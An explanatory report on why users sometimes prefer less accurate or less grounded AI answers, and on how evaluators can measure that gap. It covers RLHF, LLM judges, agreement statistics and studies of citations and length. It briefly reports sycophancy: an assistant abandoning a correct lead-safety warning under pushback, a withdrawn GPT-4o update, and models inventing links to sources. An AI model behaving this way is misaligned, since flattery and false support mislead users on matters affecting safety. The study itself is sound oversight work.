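# When users prefer less reliable AI answers: measuring the gap and overseeing assistants despite it

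## User preference, accuracy and groundedness

Companies that run AI assistants learn what users think of the answers from thumbs-up buttons, votes between two versions of a reply, and counts of who comes back the next day. They use these records to compare models, choose which one to release, and train the next one. But people sometimes like an answer that is wrong, or one that its own sources do not support, so a developer who relies on ratings alone may train the next assistant to give such answers.

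In an invented example, a parent writes that the tap water in an old house may contain lead, and asks whether boiling makes it safe. One answer correctly explains in two sentences that boiling does not remove lead and slightly concentrates it as water evaporates, and recommends bottled water or a filter certified for lead until test results come back. The other answer runs to four paragraphs. It warmly praises the question, recommends a rolling boil of three minutes, explains how to cool and store the water, and ends with a useful checklist for getting the tap tested. This answer is wrong on the point that matters most, since boiling kills germs but does not remove metals. The parent could easily prefer it anyway.

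### Accuracy, groundedness and reliability

An answer is accurate if what it says is true. Evaluators judge this by comparing the answer with a reference answer or by asking experts. An answer is grounded if its claims are supported by the sources it cites or by those the assistant received with the question. The survey *Grounding and Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes grounding, where a claim must trace back to a document in a knowledge base the user has chosen, from factuality, where it must trace back to commonly agreed knowledge of the world.

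An answer can be accurate or grounded without being both. Suppose the short answer cites a page about limescale. Boiling does not remove lead, so the answer is true, but the cited page does not support it. Now suppose the parent uploads a kettle seller's leaflet claiming that boiling removes heavy metals, and asks for a summary. A summary that repeats the claim is fully grounded but false. *A Glitch in the Matrix?* (2023) defines a grounded answer as one that is consistent with the information in the prompt, even if that information is invented.

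The more common problem is probably a citation that looks right but doesn't support the claim. The long answer could link to a genuine public-health page on boiling water to kill bacteria, which has no bearing on lead. For this reason, *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu et al., 2025) sorts citations by whether they support a claim, are irrelevant to it or contradict it. Benchmarks also measure accuracy and groundedness separately. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) has separate tasks for answers from a model's own memory, from web search and from a supplied document, while *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) covers only long answers based on a document in the prompt. *The FACTS Leaderboard* also reports an average over all its tasks, which can rise even when the score on one task falls.

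Reliability covers accuracy, groundedness and whether the assistant keeps to a correct answer when the user raises an unfounded objection. If the parent replies that a neighbour has boiled his water for years without harm, and the assistant then withdraws its warning, it has been unreliable over the conversation even though its first answer was accurate. Giving way like this is a form of sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating the user when independent judgement would not support it.

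The other side of the comparison is the preference signal, meaning any record of what a user liked. Examples include a return visit and a user rating, which is a closed-form judgement such as a thumbs-up, a vote or a score. An open-text response, in which users comment in their own words on an answer or on why they chose it, can provide far more information but is harder to count.

A preference-reliability gap exists when the answer or system that users prefer is the less reliable one on a stated measure. The measure has to be stated because the ranking can change with it. The long answer about lead, for example, is less reliable on the safety of the water but more reliable on advice about testing. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, use a closely related term for cases where the assistant that best holds to correct answers under pressure is not the one users rate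 highest.

### Two kinds of AI feedback system

"AI feedback" can mean a machine's comments on a person's work, or a person's opinion of the machine, reported to its developer.

A feedback assistant comments on something the user has made or done, such as an essay, a program or a practice session. In one of Naveed and Fain's tasks, people drafted a complaint about a wrong delivery and an assistant advised them on the draft without rewriting it. Accuracy here means that the faults the assistant names are real and the praise is deserved. Groundedness means that the comments concern what the writer actually wrote. Asking users to rate such a system is awkward because they are rating criticism of their own work.

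A rating channel carries feedback from users to the developer. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, tried five signals on Meta's social chatbots: whether the user writes again within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, and written feedback. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), also at Meta, include two others in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*: the mood of the user's next message and whether the user returns the following day. Some signals therefore reach the developer without the user deciding to give an opinion. This feedback also informs decisions about release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes trials in which a small number of users get a candidate model while the company monitors their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use.

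The same product can give users feedback on their work and collect ratings that influence its next version. If a writing tutor has a thumbs-up button under each comment and students click it more often for praise, the next version may well praise more.

### Comparing two answers

Ratings of single answers are hard to compare because one user may give four stars where another would give three. Evaluators therefore often use pairwise comparison, in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Some interfaces allow a tie. Others record the strength of the preference on a five- or eight-point scale, though developers commonly reduce this to a plain choice before training on it. The win rate of an answer or system is the percentage of its comparisons that it wins. Because systems face opponents of different strength, analysts usually also fit a Bradley-Terry model,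 a logistic model that converts the choices into scores and can estimate how much features such as length influence those choices.

An assistant can have a high win rate and still give wrong answers. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative shown, and that both may be incorrect. Miroyan and colleagues also don't treat the preferred answer as the correct one. They still have good reason to want the user's vote, because only the person who wrote the prompt knows what it was for. An expert can say whether boiling water removes lead, but not whether a parent who asks about it wants a yes or no or a plan for the week.

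Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, and many evaluators now use an LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares answers, usually against a written list of criteria. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites agreement of over 80 per cent between strong judges and human preferences on general chat, along with two known faults: the order of the answers affects judges' decisions, and judges favour their own writing. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) observes that human preference remains an important reference for validating automatic judges. But agreement with human preferences can't show whether people choose the accurate answer, because a judge that perfectly imitates parents who pick the boiling advice will pick it too. A judge is more likely to catch the error if the evaluator supplies a reference answer or the source document.

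### From ratings to a trained assistant

The standard method has the name reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In outline, following Lambert, it goes like this.

1. The developer takes a model that has learned to continue text and trains it further on examples of questions with good answers. After this the model replies to a question, where before it might have carried on the sentence.
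2. The model writes two or more answers to each of many prompts, and people mark the better one. Each record holds a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer.
3. The developer trains a reward model on these records. This is usually another copy of the language model with a small added layer that puts out one number, a score for a prompt and an answer together. Training pushes the score of the chosen answer above the score of the rejected one. Only the difference between the two counts, and no outside standard of quality enters.
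4. The assistant generates answers to a fresh set of prompts and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm then changes the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A penalty on distance from the starting model limits how far the text can drift.

Thumbs and hearts rate a single reply, with no rejected alternative to compare it with, so the third step changes slightly. Han and colleagues had hearts on only about 0.1 per cent of messages, so they oversampled hearted replies to make up a tenth of a million-example training set. They then trained a model to estimate the probability that a reply would get a heart. In reinforcement learning they combined this model with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, weighting helpfulness at 0.7, safety at 0.3 and hearts at 0, 0.1 or 0.3 in three versions of the assistant.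 Nie and colleagues trusted user behaviour less, because it stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. They based their main reward on trained annotators' comparisons. Of their models of user behaviour, they ended up using only those that predicted a thumbs-up or a continued conversation, and used these to help select training examples.

Developers decide what kind of assistant to build when they choose reward signals and how to weight them. OpenAI says its reward signals cover, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. It suspects that a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the sycophantic GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025.

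The reward model can spread raters' mistakes beyond the answers they rated. If raters favour the long answer about lead, the record shows a winning answer that contains praise, a checklist and a false claim. The reward model cannot check whether the claim is true. It learns whatever features separate winners from losers across many such records, then uses them to score answers to prompts that no person has rated. The assistant can therefore pick up the raters' habits, even on subjects they never saw.

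For mathematics and code, developers supplement preference training with rewards from automatic checks of the result. Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style. But many requests can't be checked this way. Only about a fifth of the prompts that Miroyan and colleagues collected were factual look-ups, and a comment on the tone of an email is even harder to verify by program than a factual answer.

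### Three reasons for the same vote

Three people might vote for the long answer about lead for different reasons, but the developer's log would hold three identical entries. Oversight is the work that developers, deployers, auditors and regulators do to find and correct an assistant's faults. They have to distinguish between the reasons for the votes, because a fix for one does not address the others.

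The parent cannot see the error, because nothing on the screen reveals it and someone who knew that boiling leaves lead in the water would not have asked. The parent is an invented example, but *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) fact-checked 50 real conversations and found two in which the user picked the answer with the most mistakes. The remedy is to supply the missing knowledge through an expert, a reference answer, or the relevant source passage shown beside the claim. Collecting more votes does not help, because a large sample averages out only random mistakes. A thousand parents with the same gap in their knowledge would just make the preference for the wrong answer look more certain.

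A plumber votes for the same answer even though he knows its boiling advice is wrong, because he can skip that advice and wants the checklist. He would learn nothing new from an expert review. His choice is also reasonable, as people can sensibly give up some precision for speed, ease or encouragement when the stakes are low. Users may also be trying to avoid effort. In *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), the style of explanation that most improved users' accuracy ranked third in their preference.

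An answer with both the correct warning and the checklist would solve the problem. Where no answer offers both, somebody has to decide how much accuracy to give up for what users prefer. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes a floor for factual accuracy, which developers would measure by benchmarks and forecasting scores, independently of rater approval. *It Matters How You Say It* suggests showing users the trade-off and letting them choose between ease and depth according to the stakes. These proposals are compatible for most questions, because a short answer can be as true as a deep one. They conflict when a user would knowingly choose the false answer. In the case of lead, the argument for the floor is stronger, because the child who drinks the water has no say in that choice.

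The last voter, a tenant at the end of a long and anxious conversation, presses thumbs-up to say thank you. She is rating the experience much more than the content. Han and colleagues observed that users often give hearts to close a conversation on a warm note. Speed can also affect users' judgement, and Lambert remarks that they may think a reasoning model less intelligent if it replies too fast. The problem here is that a thumbs-up doesn't separate accuracy from pleasantness. The developer can ask separately whether the advice was correct and whether the conversation was pleasant, or can treat the thumbs-up as a measure of pleasantness only and not use it in claims about accuracy.

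Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about paid annotators in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. Some annotators have no opinion but answer because the task requires it, some form a preference on the spot, and some interpret the question differently from their colleagues. For example, "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Ghafouri and colleagues propose excluding or giving less weight to answers with no opinion behind them, improving how the question is asked when annotators form preferences on the spot, and fixing the question when annotators interpret it differently. Repeating the question does not reveal differences in interpretation, because each annotator may answer consistently.

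Pointing out the error and asking again could distinguish the three voters in the example. The parent would presumably switch, the plumber would keep the same vote, and the tenant might say that she had not been judging the advice at all. The test is imperfect because some people will switch just to look sensible, and it depends on the user accepting the correction. One user in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and took the factually correct replies for propaganda. That user would quite likely reject a correction from the same assistant too.

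## Measuring preference and reliability on the same answers

To measure a preference-reliability gap, an evaluator needs users' choices and reliability scores for the same pairs of answers. The evaluator first picks prompts whose answers someone can check, then asks users to choose between unlabelled answers. Other people or programs score the same answers for accuracy and, separately, for groundedness. The evaluator then measures how much the scorers agree and compares the users' choices with the scores.

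### Choosing prompts and pairs

Ordinary chat logs contain few checkable prompts. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* examined 50 conversations, in which people mostly wanted recommendations, emotional support or a view on politics or morals. Only 12 responses made factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. An evaluator who wants 1,000 factual pairs from such logs may have to search several thousand conversations.

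Starting from a subject with settled answers is quicker. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions from HealthTap, a site where doctors answer the public. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, built prompts from news articles to summarise, product specifications and the titles of how-to guides. Answers to such prompts are easier to check, but voters are then judging answers to somebody else's question and have to guess what the asker wanted. Where possible, the evaluator should restrict the topic and keep real users voting on their own questions.

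The two answers must also differ in reliability, because a choice between two correct answers can't show whether users prefer the less reliable one. Researchers can collect answers from two systems and keep the pairs in which exactly one is right, or they can have one model write variants on purpose. Hosking and colleagues did the latter with hidden instructions that changed the tone, which gives more, but not full, control over style. Their instruction to sound cautious raised the share of refusals from 3.5 to 24 per cent, and they had to leave refusals out of the main comparison. Researchers who make variants should therefore score each one again.

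### Collecting the choices

Voters should not know who or what wrote each answer, because in Shekar and colleagues' study people trusted accurate AI answers more when told that a doctor had given them. The evaluator should also randomise which answer appears first, which lets them check whether position mattered. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where people compare two anonymous models. The model shown first won 49.94 per cent of the time, so position bias was negligible.

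The voters should resemble the people who will use the assistant. Experts notice errors that lay users miss, so a panel of doctors cannot show whether patients prefer the wrong answer. For a tool aimed at researchers, researchers are the right voters. Expert and user choices do overlap. Miroyan and colleagues found that three experts judging 100 Search Arena conversations agreed with the original user 68 per cent of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

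The evaluator also has to decide whether voters can open the sources. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) used two collections of votes on scientific answers in which the annotators had access to the cited papers. Showing the sources tests whether people check answers when they can, while hiding them tests first impressions, which may be closer to how people read on a phone. If the budget allows, the evaluator can assign voters to the two conditions at random and record who opens a source.

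The people who vote on which answer they prefer should not also be asked to check the answers for errors. Hosking and colleagues asked one group to rate overall quality by whatever criteria they liked, and another to mark specific errors before rating quality. The second group's quality ratings correlated more strongly with the errors. An evaluator who makes voters fact-check first will therefore probably find a smaller gap between preference and reliability than exists in ordinary use.

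### How the wording changes the result

*Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) paired AI answers with answers that real users had posted to the same questions on Zhihu, Quora or Reddit. A hundred students judged every pair, in random order and without knowing which answer was which. They chose the answer that looked more like the work of a real platform user, and the one they would prefer to like or endorse. In 134 pairs the AI answer was "direct", meaning that the model wrote it without an example to imitate or a later revision. Most students judged the AI answer less human-like in 93.3 per cent of these pairs, but most preferred it in 60.4 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 52.0 to 68.3).

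Both figures come from the same students reading the same text. With only the first question, the evaluator would have reported a heavy loss for the AI answers, and with only the second, a modest win. In 56.7 per cent of pairs, the majority favoured different answers on the two questions. Zhang and colleagues note that both questions were on one page, so answering one may have primed the other. The result shows that wording matters, but neither question was about truth, so it does not show whether the preferred answers were less reliable.

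The main part of the study compared AI answers with votes on the platforms, across 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions. Because a popular question attracts more votes to all its answers, Zhang and colleagues ranked each answer only against others to the same question, then grouped the ranks into four engagement levels. They asked language models to write an answer for each level. For higher levels, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step justification. Among the real answers, those with more emotional and expressive force tended to get more votes, while those with more explicit logic tended to get very slightly fewer. A predictor trained on the AI answers could rank other AI answers by engagement level almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.947) but could not do so for real answers (−0.073).

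Four LLM judges did little better at ranking the real answers, with average correlations from −0.13 to 0.18, which is a good reason not to substitute a model for the users. But human preferences also differed between groups. The students mostly preferred the heavily reasoned AI answers, while platform readers did not reward explicit reasoning. A reader who passes an answer in a feed and a student who must choose between two may want different things, so the evaluator has to specify whose preferences the evaluation measures.

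Results can also depend on whether people judge the parts or the whole. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), people assessed comments on ableist language from two annotators, a human and an AI. Sentence by sentence, they agreed with the two about equally often. When asked which annotator they preferred, 43.9 per cent chose the AI, 23.4 per cent chose the human, and 32.7 per cent had no preference.

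A plain question such as "Which answer would you rather have received?" is enough to measure preference. A separate group can say which answer they think is more accurate, which helps explain the preference. The parent would pick the long answer about lead for both questions, but the plumber would call the short one more accurate.

### Scoring the same answers

Lay readers are poor judges of accuracy. In Hosking and colleagues' second experiment, crowdworkers marked factual errors in 4.3 per cent of answers written without any instruction about tone. The three researchers checked a subset more carefully and found errors in 20.3 per cent. For answers that misstated material in the prompt, a form of ungroundedness, the figures were 5.0 and 15.2 per cent. The models date from 2023 and their error rates are out of date, but the gap between crowdworkers and researchers reflects how well readers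 spot errors. Crowdworkers' general impression of an answer also affected their marks. They were more likely to call an answer factually wrong when it belonged to a different prompt, although an off-topic statement can be true.

It is therefore safer to measure accuracy with experts or reference answers. Shekar and colleagues asked four practising physicians whether each AI answer was accurate, and the physicians could reply "yes", "maybe" or "no". They counted an answer as highly accurate if nobody said "no" and at most two said "maybe", which left 44 per cent in the low-accuracy group. Lay participants then rated a selection of the same answers, mixed with doctors' answers from the site, without knowing the source. They rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers. The models have changed a great deal since, but the design is still good because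 the experts and the public judged identical text.

Anyone scoring groundedness needs the source open, but a careful lay reader can often do it. Miroyan and colleagues automated the scoring with a language model that split each answer into claims, paired each claim with its citation and compared the claim with the cited page. Scraping problems and cost limited them to about 800 conversations.

The evaluator also needs to set a rule for scoring long answers before seeing any votes. A count of true sentences could give the long answer about lead a high score despite its false claim about boiling. If the user's safety depends on one claim, the evaluator should mark the answer correct or incorrect based on that claim, and can also report the share of claims that are supported.

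LLM scorers make large samples affordable but lose some accuracy. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collected 13 studies that compared such scorers with experts and found agreement between 66 and 96 per cent, with a median of 83. If the model compares two answers instead of checking each against a reference, the evaluator should run the comparison in both orders, as Hou and colleagues did. *Before the Action* (2026) describes the same precaution and averages the two verdicts. It is sensible to have the model score every answer and experts score a random sample, plus every answer on which a mistake could hurt someone.

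### Agreement between scorers

The simplest statistic is raw agreement, the share of answers on which two scorers give the same verdict. It flatters them when nearly all answers are correct, because two people who say "correct" without reading will agree almost every time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each kept their own proportions of "correct" and "wrong" but assigned the labels at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. One study in the healthcare review reported 80 per cent raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59 on the same data, which implies chance agreement of about 51 per cent.

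Kappa can also mislead when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two scorers read 100 answers and each calls five of them wrong, but never the same five. They agree on 90. Chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, so kappa is −0.05, about what they would get by guessing. Gwet's AC1, whose estimate of chance agreement is less affected by uneven labels, gives 0.89 for the same data. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports raw agreement, kappa and AC1 together for this reason. In some of its subsets, kappa fell to exactly 0 because one annotator gave every item the same label.

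But AC1 makes agreement look too good for this purpose. The evaluator is looking for errors, and the two scorers in the example did not agree on a single one. It helps to also report how many answers both scorers call wrong, out of all those that either calls wrong, which here is none out of ten. A low kappa can also reflect real disagreement. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three language models annotated the same material under identical instructions and reached an average kappa of only 0.118.

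Evaluators often use Krippendorff's alpha when there are more than two scorers or a graded scale, and it is interpreted in much the same way. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of multilingual ability, found an alpha of 0.82 among three LLM judges and 0.69 among three humans. The LLM judges may share the same mistakes, so their higher alpha does not mean they are more accurate. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, crowdworkers agreed reasonably well on factual errors, with an AC1 of 0.64, but in the second, which had a similar set-up, crowdworkers missed most of the errors that the researchers found.

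A fair standard for an LLM judge is how well human experts agree with each other. *DeepSurvey* (2026) reports an average kappa of 0.646 between its judge and each expert, compared with 0.696 between experts. It also replaces one expert at a time with the judge and recalculates the whole panel's agreement. If agreement barely changes, the judge scores roughly like another expert, including where the experts are wrong.

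### Crossing the two results

In an invented example, an evaluator has 1,000 pairs of answers, each with exactly one correct answer. The correct answer is the longer one in half of the pairs and the shorter one in the rest.

| Pairs | Users chose the correct answer | Users chose the wrong answer | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer longer (500) | 380 | 120 | 76% |
| Wrong answer longer (500) | 180 | 320 | 36% |
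| All pairs (1,000) | 560 | 440 | 56% |

The gap appears in the middle row, where nearly two in three users choose the wrong answer when it is longer. With 500 pairs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 36 per cent who choose the correct answer runs from about 32 to 40, well below 50, so chance is a poor explanation. Anyone who saw only the bottom row would miss this and conclude that users slightly prefer correct answers.

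A version of the Bradley-Terry model separates the two influences:

logit P(A preferred) = b_c × (difference in correctness) + b_s × (difference in style)

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the probability that users prefer A divided by the probability that they prefer B. The difference in correctness is 1 if only A is correct, −1 if only B is, and 0 if both are correct or both are wrong. In this example, style means length, so the difference in style is 1 if A is longer and −1 if B is. The weights b_c and b_s measure how strongly the differences in correctness and style, respectively, are associated with users' choices.

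If A is the correct answer in every pair, the correctness difference is always 1. When A is longer, the style difference is also 1, and b_c + b_s = ln(0.76/0.24) = 1.15. When A is shorter, the style difference is −1, and b_c − b_s = ln(0.36/0.64) = −0.58. Solving the two equations gives b_c = 0.29 and b_s = 0.86, so length counts for about three times as much as correctness. The model predicts that 57 per cent of users would choose the correct answer over an incorrect one of equal length, and that 70 per cent would choose the longer of two equally correct answers. The correctness weight is small, but its interval, from about 0.15 to 0.43, excludes zero.

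With these weights, a preference for longer answers can lead users to favour the less reliable system. Suppose one assistant always writes the longer answer and is right in only 300 of 1,000 pairs, while its rival is right in the other 700. At the rates in the table, the first assistant wins 76 per cent of the pairs where it is right and 64 per cent of those where it is wrong, or 676 pairs in all. Its win rate is 68 per cent, even though it is wrong more than twice as often as its rival.

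In this example, two rates determine two weights exactly, so the evaluator cannot tell from the fit whether correctness matters more in short answers than in long ones. Testing this requires pairs whose answers are equally long, or pairs in which both answers are right. The example also assumes that the scorer makes no mistakes. If an LLM scorer mislabelled the wrong answer as correct in a random 17 per cent of pairs, b_c would drop from 0.29 to 0.19 while b_s stayed at about 0.85, making users appear less sensitive to correctness than they are.

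The interval also assumes 500 independent votes. If 50 people cast ten votes each and their habits differ moderately (a correlation of 0.1 between votes by the same person), the interval widens to about 30 to 42. Public data often lack the user identifiers needed for this correction. Zilinskas and colleagues had none, and *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that they are also missing from the data from Arena, the largest public voting site, where one person may have voted many times.

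When many systems are compared, the statistical model must also include a term for each system's overall strength. Hou and colleagues also allowed for differences between question types and subjects, so that a system that received easy questions would not distort the weights. Zilinskas and colleagues entered thirteen features of presentation at once, each as a standardised difference between the two answers. On the same votes, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 20.4 per cent higher odds of winning when the model included only formatting, and 11.0 per cent higher odds when it also included length and language. For an answer that would otherwise win half the time, 11 per cent higher odds means winning about 53 times in 100. Long answers usually contain more bold text and more lists, so each feature's weight depends on which others the analyst includes.

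Leaderboards use the same method and call it style control. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), Arena has shown the adjusted ranking by default since May 2025. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes the adjustment as an estimate of what people would prefer if all answers had the same style. But these rankings have no correctness term, because nobody has scored the answers for correctness. If longer answers are right more often, the weight for length includes some of the credit for being right, and the adjustment removes that credit. With accuracy scores for the same answers, an evaluator can estimate the weights for length and correctness together.

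### Common faults

The most basic fault is to measure accuracy on one set of tasks and approval on another, as in Naveed and Fain's comparison of four assistant personas. An assistant's accuracy score could then come from quiz questions and its approval from help with letters, without any user having preferred a wrong answer. Comparisons between leaderboards and benchmarks have the same weakness. Zilinskas and colleagues found that the French votes ranked 38 models much like the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad summary of benchmark results (rank correlation 0.72, or 0.70 after controlling for formatting). Such correlations describe the models' overall standing, and users could still choose wrong answers in thousands of individual pairs.

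A correlation between style and votes also does not show that style caused the votes. On Compar:IA, the advantage of bold text was 30.1 per cent in conversations with one user message and 7.4 per cent in longer ones. People may notice formatting less as they become absorbed in the content, but users also decide for themselves whether to carry on, and those who do may have different questions or may have received better answers. Even the overall advantage could arise because bold text sways voters or because better models structure their answers more clearly, and Zilinskas and colleagues say their data cannot determine how much each contributes. Separating the two effects takes an experiment that holds the content fixed. For the question about lead, the evaluator would write a short and a long answer for both the right claim and the wrong one, then assign pairs of these four answers to voters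 at random. The longer answers must not add useful advice, or the comparison would again mix style with quality.

Many analyses drop ties. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found that 30 to 40 per cent of the votes in three Arena datasets were draws. Draws were about a third more likely than usual on prompts that a language model had labelled very easy or highly objective. Answers to these prompts can often be checked, so dropping ties discards votes where accuracy is easiest to measure. Tang and colleagues found that ignoring draws when updating the ratings improved the accuracy of predicting the next vote by 1 to 3 per cent. But for measuring the gap, a tie between a right and a wrong answer is informative, because it shows that the user either did not notice the error or did not mind it. If the invented sample had another 500 pairs that ended in ties,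 an accurate summary would be that 37 per cent of users chose the correct answer, 29 per cent the wrong one and 33 per cent neither.

Evaluators who want to include ties can use the Bradley-Terry-Davidson model, which has a separate parameter for them. *Before the Action* uses it for an LLM judge. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) uses it for human voters and adds terms for their age, ethnicity and politics. A vote that both answers are bad needs its own category, because counting it as a tie would group users who rejected both answers with users who were happy with either.

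Finally, averaging over all prompts can hide the result. Suppose the 1,000 factual pairs are part of a sample of 5,000, and the other 4,000 prompts ask for poems, recipes and holiday plans. The 320 pairs in which the user chose a longer wrong answer make up 32 per cent of the factual pairs but only 6.4 per cent of the whole sample. The style weight can also mislead, because people may want more detail in a travel plan than in an answer about a date of birth. In Search Arena, length had less than half as much weight on factual look-ups as on all prompts together. A weight from the full sample would therefore overstate how much length affects users' choices on questions where accuracy can be checked.

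## Checking whether citations, length and confidence pass for accuracy

Someone who doesn't know the answer can still see how long a reply is, how many links it contains and how sure it sounds. These are reasonable clues, because a well-researched answer usually has more to cite and better grounds for confidence. They mislead when an answer has links or a firm tone without the research to support them.

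### Citations and length in Search Arena

Miroyan and colleagues opened Search Arena in March 2025 as a separate tab on the Chatbot Arena voting site. A visitor asked a question, read answers from two unnamed models that could search the web, and could then vote for one. Over seven weeks, 11,650 people in 136 countries held 24,069 conversations with 13 models and cast 12,652 votes. About 58 per cent of the prompts were in English, and more than a fifth of the conversations included more than one question.

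In Miroyan and colleagues' Bradley-Terry model, which uses normalised differences between the two answers, length had a weight of 0.334, so an answer with a one-unit advantage in length would win about 58 of 100 otherwise even contests. On factual look-ups, length's weight was 0.156, or about 54 wins in 100. The number of citations had a weight of 0.209, or about 55 wins in 100.

Miroyan and colleagues then compared the effects of supporting, irrelevant and contradicting citations in about 800 conversations, roughly 100 for each type of request, where a language model had labelled the citations. The number of supporting citations had a weight of 0.285 and the number of irrelevant ones 0.273, so an answer with an advantage in either wins about 57 comparisons in 100. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. They conclude that users do not distinguish between supporting and irrelevant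 citations.

Many of the irrelevant citations would be hard to spot. Some models invented a connection between the claim and the page, some cited a page on a related subject, and some made inferences that went slightly beyond the text. The public-health page in the lead example would belong in this group, and a parent would have to read it with some care to see the problem.

Miroyan and colleagues stress that the analysis is correlational. A thorough system may collect more sources of every kind, and users may like the thoroughness rather than the links. Some of the data fit this explanation. Models with a larger search context, which take in more retrieved text, cited more sources. One of them, sonar-pro, won 63.9 per cent of its contests with the larger context and 57.6 per cent with a medium one.

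There are two other reasons to interpret the near-equal weights carefully. Each count is normalised separately, so one irrelevant citation could still matter more or less to a voter than one supporting citation. And if the labelling model wrongly called some good citations irrelevant, part of their appeal would be counted in the irrelevant group, bringing the two weights closer together. The result for contradicting citations is weaker still. Users may overlook contradictions, or 800 conversations may contain too few of them to show that users mind.

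Voters responded to more than the links. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, cited fewer sources than similar models without reasoning, yet the three most successful models on the site were all reasoning models. Miroyan and colleagues also entered Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental in the ordinary chat arena, with and without web search, and switched off the search version's inline citations. Over 544 contests the two versions did about equally well, but users favoured the search version on factual look-ups (p = 0.012). Since they saw no citations, they must have been reacting to the text. Search-based answers usually had more exact dates, names and statistics, though nobody checked whether these were correct.

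After allowing for the number of citations, answers also did slightly better if they cited technical sites such as Stack Overflow, community blogs or social media, and slightly worse if they cited Wikipedia. When Miroyan and colleagues read some of the losing answers, they found questions about current events, such as a sports story, for which an encyclopedia was out of date. They also found citations to long, broad articles that did not address the question directly. Voters who marked down such answers may have noticed a real fault in the source.

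### Researchers who could open the sources

In August 2026, Hou and colleagues reported that scientific readers preferred answers with fewer citations. They analysed two collections of votes, SciArena and ResearchQA. SciArena has 12,249 usable comparisons by 102 researchers, covering 23 models. ResearchQA has only 169, made by 31 annotators with doctoral-level training, and all are between GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows the change in an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points, for each standard deviation by which it exceeded its rival on a given measure.

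| Feature of the answer | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| More diverse citations | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| More citations in total | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| More mismatched citations | not measured | −10.1 |
| Greater length | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 |
| More content that the rival lacks | +4.2 | not significant |

Hou and colleagues measured diversity with Shannon's index, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each source's share of the answer's citations. An answer that cites one paper four times scores 0. An answer that cites four papers once each scores 2, and so does one that cites the same four papers three times each, although it has twelve citations. When diversity is held constant, extra citations are mostly repeats of papers already cited, so the researchers' dislike of long citation lists seems to be largely a dislike of repetition.

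This could explain much of the contrast with Search Arena, where the model included the number of cited sources but no separate term for their diversity. Answers there that cited more sources probably also cited a wider range of them, which the researchers liked too. Miroyan and colleagues released their data, so anyone could check this by adding Shannon's index to the model.

SciArena and Search Arena also differed in where the citations came from. In SciArena, both models wrote from the same retrieved documents, so an extra citation did not reflect extra searching. In Search Arena, each system ran its own search, so a longer list of sources could mean that it had searched further.

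The voters and their topics also differed. Researchers read citations as part of their work, and the questions were scientific, whereas Search Arena users asked about topics ranging from market prices to health. But expertise does not remove every surface preference. Length swayed the specialist ResearchQA annotators far more than any feature of the citations did. Hou and colleagues suggest that differences in annotators, procedure and the answers compared may explain why length mattered in one collection and not in the other.

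The two studies do not conflict over irrelevant citations, because Hou and colleagues did not test whether the cited papers supported the claims. They counted a citation as mismatched if a numbered marker had no entry in the reference list or an entry had no marker in the text, which readers can see without opening the cited papers. The annotators had access to the papers, but the analysis does not show how often they used it, so it is unknown whether researchers would have caught the irrelevant citations that Search Arena users apparently missed.

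Hou and colleagues also gave the same pairs to four open-weight LLM judges, none of which could open the sources. In SciArena, all four favoured diverse citations more strongly than the researchers did, by 5.2 to 7.5 points. Skywork, the only judge trained as a reward model, penalised a higher total number of citations by 12.8 points and Llama by 2.1, while Gemma and Qwen showed no significant effect. Llama, Gemma and Qwen favoured longer answers in SciArena, where the researchers had no clear preference. In ResearchQA, none of the judges penalised mismatched citations as strongly as the researchers did.

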